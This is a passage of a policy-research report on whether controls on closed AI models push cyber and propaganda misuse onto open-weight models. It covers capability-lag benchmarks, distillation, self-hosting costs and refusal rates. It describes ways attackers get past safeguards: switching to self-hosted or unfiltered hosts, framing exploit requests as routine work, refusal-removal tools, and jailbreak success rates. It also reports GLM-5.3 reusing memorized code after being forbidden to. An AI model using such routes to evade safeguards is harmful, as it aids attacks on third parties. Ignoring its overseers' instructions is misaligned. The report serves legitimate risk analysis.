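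The known self-hosters are also likely to be less careful than the hidden ones. A skilled group that runs a model privately, cleans up its servers and gives no interviews may never appear in this evidence. If such groups' campaigns do more damage than average, the evidence misses a larger share of the harm than of the campaigns.

Motives are hard to establish for a similar reason. The provider usually loses track of an attacker after a ban, and an investigator who later finds the attacker's server may not know which accounts the attacker had lost. The Zhuhai case is unusually informative because Palo Alto Networks had the server and OpenAI could check its own records, but the order of events is still unknown.

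### Data that could show a causal shift

The most direct test would be to follow attackers after a ban. Providers already share the web addresses, malware and other traces they find in an investigation. If they attached the date of each refusal and ban, security companies could look for the same traces in later attacks and record which model the attacker used. With enough cases, they could estimate the share of banned or refused attackers who moved to open-weight models. The estimate would be low, because some attackers would change their traces and others would never be found.

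For every attack server they examine, investigators also need to record which model it used, the address it sent model requests to, and any refusals in the logs. The address shows whether the attacker self-hosted the model or used DeepSeek's service. Attack software often stores this information in its configuration files. Regular samples of exposed ARTEX installations could show whether DeepSeek's share was rising, although they would miss attackers who hid their control panels.

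A rise in open-weight use after a new control wouldn't prove that the control caused it. Better models and lower prices would have the same effect. Researchers would need to compare groups, for instance attackers whose requests a new filter blocked and similar attackers whose provider hadn't introduced it yet. If the first group moved to open weights sooner, and had refusals in their logs shortly before the move, the case for displacement would be much stronger.

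It is hard to tell whether the US ban on two closed models, Fable and Mythos, in June 2026 pushed misuse onto open-weight models. GLM-5.2 came out four days after the ban, so a move to open weights that month could have been a response to either event. Anthropic also found no hacking campaigns that used Fable or Mythos, so few attackers, if any, would have had to switch models because of the ban.

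Given that finding, researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that attackers moved between Anthropic's own models. Anthropic applies its strictest automatic blocks for hacking to its most capable models. A blocked attacker can switch to an older Claude model, a rival's service or an open-weight model. Some of the attackers in the September report may already have moved from Fable to Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, where Anthropic could still see them and close their accounts.

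## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in running attacks

An attacker who moves from a closed model to an open-weight one usually gets a weaker model, and the size of the gap affects how much harm the attacker can still do. Government institutes and private testers have measured the gap for hacking, where results are easy to check because an attack either works or fails. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, so those tests can't be used to judge the gap for propaganda, where a very small model was enough for CopyCop.

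Testers often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag in months. They give both the same tasks, find the closed model that scored about as well as the open one, and subtract the release dates. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, a little over four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it matched Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025, just under seven months earlier. AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from comparisons like these.

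### The tests behind the four-to-seven-month estimate

AISI used 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare the results with those of older models. The tasks include finding and exploiting flaws, reverse-engineering software, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest eight would usually require someone with more than ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

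The long attack takes place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing. This one, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models for hacking, so on long attacks V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by more than seven months. The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

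The lag had still shrunk. In internal tests, AISI had found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed ones.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached the same match for hacking by a different method. CAISI combined the results of several benchmarks using item response theory, which statisticians developed for exams in which students answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

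p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. On its published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance of success to about 91 percent. GLM-5.2's estimated hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Its estimated overall ability, which also covers software, science and mathematics, was close to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

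The two institutes' agreement makes the four-month figure more credible. But CAISI's method gives each model a single score for hacking ability, which assumes that a model's strength on one kind of task carries over to the others. AISI's results suggest that it doesn't carry over fully to long attacks.

An open-weight model can also trail by only a few months and still be much less capable. One of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can, with partial credit for steps such as making the program crash. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. Both closed models came out in April, about two months before GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's lag was four months because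 it had caught up with February's closed models, which came out just before a large jump in ability.

### Why the lag isn't a forecast

Let F(t) be the best closed model's score at time t and O(t) the best open model's. The lag L that testers report satisfies

F(t − L) = O(t).

It is the time since closed models were as good as open ones are now. Defenders want to know how long it will take open models to become as good as closed ones are now, which is the W that satisfies

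O(t + W) = F(t).

L and W are equal only if the lag stays constant. After closed models improve suddenly, L may be four months while W is much longer. W may also be shorter than L if open developers find a quick way to copy the improvement.

General-purpose tests show the same problem. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that gain, more than twice the reported lag.

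The scores are also too uncertain to measure the lag to the nearest month. Epoch AI gave the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, a score of 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November, so closed models had passed Kimi's level somewhere between five and eight months before its release. The margin of error widens that range, because Kimi's true score could plausibly have been anything from 148.4, below GPT-5, to 159.3, above GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi. Some of that error probably affects all the models alike, since their margins are skewed in the same direction, and shared error wouldn't change their order.

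Epoch AI also revises old scores as it adds results. In October 2025, it compared a 7-point gap to the gap between the scores of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. By May 2026, its scores for those two models were less than 3 points apart. A change from 7 points to 8 in the gap between open and closed models therefore doesn't show that open models fell further behind.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI tested it together between those dates, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests.

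| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 57% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's earlier test |
| Full control of the target program, out of 41 flaws | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed runs of The Last Ones, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

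(GLM-5.2's 24 percent differs from the 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points between publications mean little.)

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine. This is the result that matters most to an attacker, and the leading models achieved it on nearly half the flaws. Kimi K3's ExploitBench score compares fairly well with the 38 percent that CAISI had measured for Opus 4.8, but much of an ExploitBench score can come from partial credit.

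Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The average step it reached is firmer evidence because it uses all ten runs. By that measure, Kimi K3 got a little over half as far as the leading closed models before its tokens ran out. UK AISI and CAISI still concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. Four closed models had already completed the range, but Kimi K3's success meant that this ability was no longer confined to monitored services.

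They did not work out a lag in months for Kimi K3, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap within weeks. Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and reported that it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 percent for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That score would put the model slightly below CAISI's result for Mythos Preview and at more than double either institute's result for GLM-5.2, though a developer's score and a government tester's aren't strictly comparable. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found the model's ability to write attack code to be more than double its predecessor's.

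In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) similarly liken GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the result as close to Mythos Preview rather than equal to it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so open-weight models came near it in a little under five months.

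Epoch AI's separate index for hacking seems to give a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The two findings may agree, depending on the date we count back from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote on October 23 that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Six to seven months before that date was late March to late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights would instead lead to February and the generation of Opus 4.6.

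If Epoch AI counts from the date of writing, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, then drops. In that case, nearly two months of the October figure would be the time since GLM-5.3's weights came out.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios based partly on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated work on several machines, and repaired its own tools. Irregular had seen closed models make this kind of progress since GPT-5.2, which came out more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks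 in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on software in public use, Mozilla's Firefox browser. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the new code before most users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the published repairs and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. For the most recent versions, it had to combine a published flaw with an undisclosed one, which Mozilla repaired after Epoch AI reported it.

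Similar attempts on Chrome cost about the same in total but failed. The experiment shows that a model can trail closed ones by months and still break into a browser with 200 million users. But the researchers did some of the preparation, by first building a realistic offline environment for the model to practise in. The experiment doesn't measure the lag, because Epoch AI didn't run a closed model alongside.

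In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that an attacker would also have to get people to visit the page. Lambert had argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed in the month after its release. By October 30, after a wave of serious flaws came to light, Lambert still largely held that view but was "nervous about it".

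Open-weight models may have become more capable again in early November, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Based on Moonshot's early results, Ament and colleagues thought it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at attacks like the one on Firefox. Those results were for a model from which Moonshot had deliberately removed hacking material.

| Open model | Tester and test | Closed models it matched | Lag |
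|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | None; below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined hacking score | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, building attacks | Close to Mythos Preview | Just under 5 months |
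| GLM-5.3 | Barry, combined hacking score | The best of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

### Why the lag is longer on long attacks

Small errors compounding over many steps widen the difference in success rates between two models, but they don't lengthen the lag in months, so they don't explain GLM-5.2's longer lag on the range. If GLM-5.2 were exactly as likely as Opus 4.6 to get each step right, it would finish a 32-step attack just as often, and the lag would still be four months.

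If the lag grows with the length of the attack, the open model must be worse at something that short tasks hardly test. It might lose track of its plan after several hours, or take longer to abandon an approach that isn't working. Developers who train mainly on short problems with clear answers would produce models like this.

A single missing skill could have the same effect. The steps on the range come in a fixed order, so a model that can't do one of them can't reach the later ones. A model that could do every step except the twelfth would score 97 percent if tested on the 32 steps separately, but would stop at step 11 on the range. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, but AISI can't tell from the model's progress whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

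Part of the difference may also come from when closed models were released, because lags measured this way can only take values that correspond to those release dates. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks apart, which accounts for the whole difference between GLM-5.2's two lags. If GLM-5.2 had performed slightly better on the range, its lag there might have been the shorter of the two.

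AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. Still, its other ranges gave similar results, and V4-Pro fell even further behind than GLM-5.2 did. The longer lag on long attacks is probably real, though the extra three months are only a rough estimate. The lag matters particularly for automated campaigns, which depend on a model working for hours without help.

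### What the tests leave out

No defenders or security software interfere with attacks in AISI's ranges, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. This makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-defended company. It may also understate the gap between open and closed models, because a weaker model that makes more failed attempts would set off more alerts on a real network. Those extra alerts would make little difference at a small firm where nobody reads them.

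On short tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and used all 96 tasks. On the range, a higher limit might have let Kimi K3 finish more often.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability when they use programs from its training data. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs, then examined the successful runs. In about 80 percent of them, Pogorelec reports, the model had drawn on code memorized from training. It could compare the altered program with the memorized original, which it can't do when an attacker targets a program that wasn't in its training data. In other tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code even though Irregular had forbidden it. Closed models also draw on memorized code, so this inflates scores for both and may not affect the gap much.

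CAISI found firmer evidence that public tests overstate GLM-5.2's ability. Z.ai had described the model's programming ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a whole program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent against 61 for Opus 4.8, and significantly below even Opus 4.6. On a well-known public test of small repairs, it scored 75 percent against 87. The wider gap on PortBench supports Clark's suspicion about benchmarks, but PortBench tasks are also bigger, so some of the gap could come from the same weakness that appeared on the range.

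Other features of the tests make open models look less capable than a determined attacker would find them. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI used the same simple agent software for every model and tested none with its refusals removed. Developers do more to get good results from their own models. For example, Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes running one long programming test inside Claude Code at maximum effort.

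"Slightly" may be an understatement, given GLM-5.3. eWeek reports that Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to further reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments. The model that AISI tested in July could therefore have been trained to build much better attacks. Few criminals could afford training on that scale, but a well-funded state could, and so could any company willing to publish the result.

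Both CAISI's report and the joint assessment tested the closed models with the outer safeguards that ordinary attackers face, such as classifiers, switched off. The measured gap is therefore what an attacker loses by leaving a closed model that does everything it is asked. For an attacker whose requests a classifier keeps blocking, the open model may be an improvement. In the earlier formula for whether controls help, the relative harm of a displaced campaign depends on the measured gap, because the formula compares that campaign with one that nobody disturbed. An attacker deciding whether to switch will instead compare the open model with the closed model as limited by its safeguards.

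Closed developers' lead over open-weight models is longer if the comparison includes unreleased models, such as Mythos Preview or the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in, than if it includes only public releases. That longer lead matters for defenders who get early access. Attackers who lose an account never had those models, so what they give up by switching to an open-weight model depends on the best closed model they could use. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model available to them was closer to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which scored 38 and 41 percent on ExploitBench, than to Mythos Preview, which scored 57 percent.

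### Distillation and the speed of catching up

Open-weight developers may stay so close partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many problems and trains its own model to reproduce the answers and any visible reasoning. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts. Distillation costs less than learning to solve the problems by trial and error, and it requires only an account, not the stronger model's weights.

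Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of more than 600 per account. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, was not one of the three.

How much distillation contributes is disputed. A White House memorandum of April 23 said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected tests. If so, the real gap is wider than the benchmarks suggest. Lebovic (2026) replied a day later in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and gave GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample.

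American officials also regard distillation as very effective, which is in some tension with the memorandum. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites one unnamed official who said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes it as striking that American companies can't extend their lead despite having far more resources, which distillation would help to explain. None of these sources measures how much distillation contributed, and the number of exchanges can't be used to estimate it, because a few thousand well-chosen examples may teach a model more than millions of routine ones.

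Stronger models may contribute less to hacking than to other skills, or may soon, because during reinforcement learning a computer can check whether an attack worked. The developer therefore doesn't need a stronger model to supply or mark the answers. Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 fits this, though a stronger model could still have helped create the practice environments, and Z.ai has a reason to play down any such help.

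If distillation speeds up open developers, restricting it would widen the gap. Suppose they would need eight months to match a new closed model on their own, and distillation saves them three. Blocking it completely would lengthen the lag from five months to eight. Closed developers can try to block distillation by verifying customers' identities, watching for accounts that send unusual numbers of similar requests, and hiding the model's reasoning. Much the same measures catch hackers, so a control on closed models could also reduce the harm done with open weights by leaving attackers a weaker model to switch to.

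The effect would take time to appear. Open-weight developers would keep the answers they had already collected, and models such as GLM-5.3 would stay as capable as they are. These developers could also distil from one another's models, which no closed developer can prevent. Hedlin proposes that closed developers sell the right to train on their models' outputs. That would have the opposite effect, since attackers could also use the resulting American open-weight models.

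## What a campaign needs from a model, and what self-hosting costs

Open-weight models' lag of several months stops an attacker from switching to them only if the campaign includes a step that they can't do and the best closed models can. Campaigns vary widely in how capable a model they need. A propagandist needs readable articles, while someone breaking into a well-maintained network may need a working attack on a flaw that nobody else has found.

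| Campaign | Hardest step for the model | Can open-weight models do it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced propaganda | Writing fluent text with the right slant, in bulk | Yes, even very small ones | Strong, from a live campaign |
| Fraud conversations | Keeping a victim's trust for weeks | Probably | Weak, mostly inference |
| Intrusion through known flaws | Adapting a published attack to a particular target and going on from there | Yes, against weak defences | Fairly strong, from tests and real intrusions |
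| Intrusion through new exploits | Finding an unknown flaw and building an attack that works | Sometimes, since August 2026 | Moderate, from tests only |

### Propaganda and fraud

CopyCop probably used a model with 8 billion parameters, so a model that size can write well enough for propaganda. Finding readers is harder, and a stronger model doesn't obviously help with that. Self-hosting also gives propagandists an advantage. Tse and colleagues point out that the provider of a closed model can mark text or images as AI-generated, whereas people who run their own copy can leave the marks out.

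Fraud conversations are harder for a model, because it has to remember what it told the victim, stay in character, and respond sensibly when the victim gets suspicious. Memory shouldn't be a problem, since Kimi K3 can take in a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words. That is probably more than a scammer and a victim would exchange in months of daily messages. But the model may still be unconvincing, and hacking tests don't measure whether it could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

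The published evidence on fraud is thin. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes a cybercrime forum post, found by the security company Alice, in which a user wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls. Another user recommended a tool that removes refusals from open-weight models. This shows that scammers are interested, but not that anyone made the calls or that they worked. Saxe predicts that open models could also keep up long romance scams, which is plausible because the same models already keep track of complicated programming jobs.

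Improvements in model ability may also stay useful for fraud longer than for propaganda. A scammer with a slightly more convincing model might take money from more victims, and so could have a reason to prefer the best closed model long after open ones are good enough to run a scam.

### Known flaws and new ones

An attacker who uses a known flaw often starts with a published attack program. The hard part is getting it to work on a particular target. The Zhuhai hacker's DeepSeek agent failed at this step in May 2026, when its targets lacked the settings the published attacks needed.

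Kimi K3, released about ten weeks later, seems much better at it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that a self-hosted copy was particularly good at adapting public attack techniques to restricted environments and at turning partial access into a complete attack. It worked out why its attempts had failed and checked each stage before starting the next. It was the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. GLM-5.2 had often surveyed the target or got through an early stage, but never finished. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had completed any of these scenarios.

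Criminals may not need a model this good. DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models were the main models in the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, which suggests that weaker models are useful against poorly defended targets. Neither Irregular's tests nor the ARTEX cases show how well an open model would perform against a company whose staff notice the intrusion and respond.

Creating a new exploit requires finding an unknown flaw and building an attack that uses it. In July 2026 Kimi K3 fell short at both. UK AISI and CAISI's exploit-building test gave it the flaws, but it never managed to run its own code. In Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research on real software, it made progress but never reached a result Irregular could verify.

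GLM-5.3 came out a month later and did much better. Z.ai reported more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects, including operating systems and browser engines, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. These are Z.ai's own figures, and they count flaws rather than working attacks, but Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. In Epoch AI's experiments, the model broke into Firefox but failed against Chrome, which suggests where its limit was this autumn.

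Some unknown flaws are much easier to exploit than a flaw in a browser. Lebovic describes a test with ten scenarios based on real, unpublished flaws, one of which allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. The model had to find and exploit each flaw. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model older than GLM-5.2, outperformed Opus 4.6. Ten scenarios are too few to rank the two models firmly, but memorized answers can't explain the result because the flaws were unpublished. An attacker looking for new flaws in one company's website may have had a good enough open model months before GLM-5.3.

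### Why the same gap matters less on easier tasks

Once a task is within an open model's reach, its distance from the frontier tells us little about how well it will do. CAISI's scale, on which 400 points multiply a model's odds of success by ten, makes this easy to see. Suppose an open model trails a closed one by 400 points. If the closed model succeeds at a task with probability p, the open model succeeds with probability

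p / (p + 10 × (1 − p)).

| Closed model's success rate | Open model's success rate | Open model's rate as a fraction of the closed model's |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.99 |
| 90% | 47% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 9% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.11 |

The gap is 400 points in every row, but an attacker who switches models loses about 1 percent of their successes on the easiest task and almost 90 percent on the hardest. If harm is proportional to success, the last column is the relative harm of a displaced campaign, which is e in the earlier inequality.

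If both models improve by the same amount, the gap stays at 400 points, but both success rates rise on every task, and so does the fraction in the last column. Developers of closed models can therefore keep a constant lead while their controls prevent less and less of any particular kind of crime. Propaganda is already close to the top row. Exploits for well-defended browsers are lower down, so controls on closed models still make a substantial difference there. The newest abilities will usually start near the bottom.

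The calculation assumes a model either completes a task or doesn't, which suits hacking better than fraud. It also treats each task separately, whereas a campaign usually contains both easy and hard ones. Attackers can combine open and closed models, so they need not switch entirely to open ones.

### What a simulated attack costs

AISI estimated that one 100-million-token run on its cyber ranges cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

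These hosted prices are based on the rates each developer advertises for using the model on its own servers, where it could monitor the requests. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so it may have paid a different amount. Someone who self-hosts pays for the machines, whether or not they are busy, instead of paying by the token.

Even $85 a run is very little to a ransomware gang, but the price differences start to matter when an attacker goes after thousands of targets. Ten thousand full-length runs would cost $850,000 with Opus, $460,000 with GLM-5.2 and $11,900 with V4-Pro.

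A low price also lets an attacker make up for a weaker model by trying repeatedly. One Opus run costs as much as 71 runs with V4-Pro. If a model has a 9 percent chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in 25 attempts about 91 percent of the time. But attempts often fail for the same reason, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will get stuck at the same step every time.

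### Memory and chips

The main hardware requirement for self-hosting is enough fast memory to hold the weights:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one high-end gaming graphics card. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 4 gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop.

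Kimi K3 has about 2.78 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits, plus a small scaling factor that brings the average to 4.25, and keeps the rest at 16. The chipmaker AMD (2026) published a breakdown of the file, which gives roughly:

- 2.72 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 = 1,445 gigabytes
- 57 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 114 gigabytes

The total is about 1,560 gigabytes, nearly a hundred times what the small model needs at 16 bits. Kimi K3 uses only about 4 percent of its parameters for each token, because it is divided into many specialised parts, called experts, and only a few run at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

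*Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that hosts the model, reports that the weights alone are slightly too large for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which has 1,536 gigabytes of memory. The same kind of server with B300 chips has 2,304 gigabytes, which is enough for the weights and leaves room for the intermediate results the model has to store as it processes text. AMD calculates that the weights and a single session of one million tokens would fill 71 percent of the memory on eight of its MI355X chips, before some other overheads.

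| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 billion | 16 | 16 GB | One high-end gaming card |
| Small model, compressed | 8 billion | 4 | About 4 GB | A laptop |
| GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 8 | About 753 GB | Eight H200 chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | Mostly 4 | About 1,560 GB | Eight B300 or MI355X chips, or 16 B200 chips |

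The row for GLM assumes the 8-bit version, which takes half the space of the 16-bit original. CAISI used that version in its tests and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that the compression hadn't significantly degraded the model. The smaller size is why GLM-5.2 can fit on the eight H200s Saxe proposed, which have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory between them, too little for the original. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, so an attacker can get much better exploits than GLM-5.2's without a bigger machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne, and probably needs about as much hardware as Kimi K3.

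Attackers can rent the chips instead of buying them. The cloud company Hyperstack describes running Kimi K3 on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips for $64 an hour. That comes to $1,536 a day, or about $46,000 for 30 days. One hour of rental costs more than an entire GLM-5.2 range run at hosted prices.

A hosting company can charge less because it shares its machines among many customers. At $64 an hour, if a run takes h hours and the machines handle n runs at once, each run costs 64 × h ÷ n dollars. A ten-hour run would cost $640 alone, or $32 if 20 ran at once. The ten hours and 20 runs are made-up figures, and running many at once might slow each one down. Renting machines to run a very large model privately therefore makes most sense for an attacker who has a lot of work for it or will pay for secrecy.

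Setting up the software has become easier. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced that vLLM, a free program for running models, supported Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, and gave a short command for starting it. But the largest open models still need compute and expertise, which Tse and colleagues think concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. Their view is reasonable for self-hosting at present, but it doesn't cover people who use such a model through someone else's servers, or propaganda, for which a laptop may be enough.

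The campaigns that need the least capable models are therefore also the easiest to hide. A propagandist can run a model without relying on any outside company, while an attacker who wants new exploits needs data-centre hardware, which usually belongs to someone else.

### Landlords and hosts

A company that rents out chips doesn't normally read what its customers' models write, but it knows who is paying and how many chips they use. If a victim traces an attack to the company's IP addresses, the company can shut the machines down, and police can ask for its records. A customer spending $46,000 a month is easier to find than someone with a gaming graphics card at home, though plenty of legitimate customers look much the same. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 and several other open-weight models on cloud servers, including for tests in which the models built exploits.

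Third-party hosts can read prompts and answers, but they may not check them. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's official weights on Moonshot's own service, which had an active filter, and through a third-party host, which did not. The same model can therefore have different protection depending on who runs it, and an attacker can choose a host with less.

An attacker who buys the hardware outright doesn't need another company to rent out the machines or host the model. But few attackers could afford the machines for Kimi K3, and a purchase on that scale leaves records with the seller. Using stolen computing power would avoid the expense, but the owner might notice that expensive chips were in use.

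### How often open-weight models refuse

Refusals by an open-weight model slow an attacker down, so they are a drawback of switching to one. For hacking, the delay seems to be small. UK AISI reported that safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open-weight models. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how much its refusals depend on the wording of a request. The model refused most of the 30 requests that had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as help with sabotage or with evading common defences. Publicly known jailbreaks didn't help much and tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten exploit-building tasks given without a malicious explanation, although each could run to 300 turns. An automated campaign is much more like the second test, since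 its software can present each job as routine security work, as GTG-1002's did.

Requests about terrorism show a similar pattern. In a pilot benchmark from July 2026, testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. Another 15 percent of the time, they warned about the danger and then helped anyway. When the testers changed only the stated purpose, from causing harm to doing research, the share of requests the models helped with rose from 17 to 42 percent. These figures combine open and closed models, and the difference between them was not clear-cut. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best. The testers asked each question once and didn't try again after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably have got more help.

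Fasano and colleagues found a much sharper contrast on hacking. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran this comparison, and others have bypassed Claude's safeguards with different methods. Still, the result fits the difference in design, since Claude has classifiers around it and a self-hosted model has only its training.

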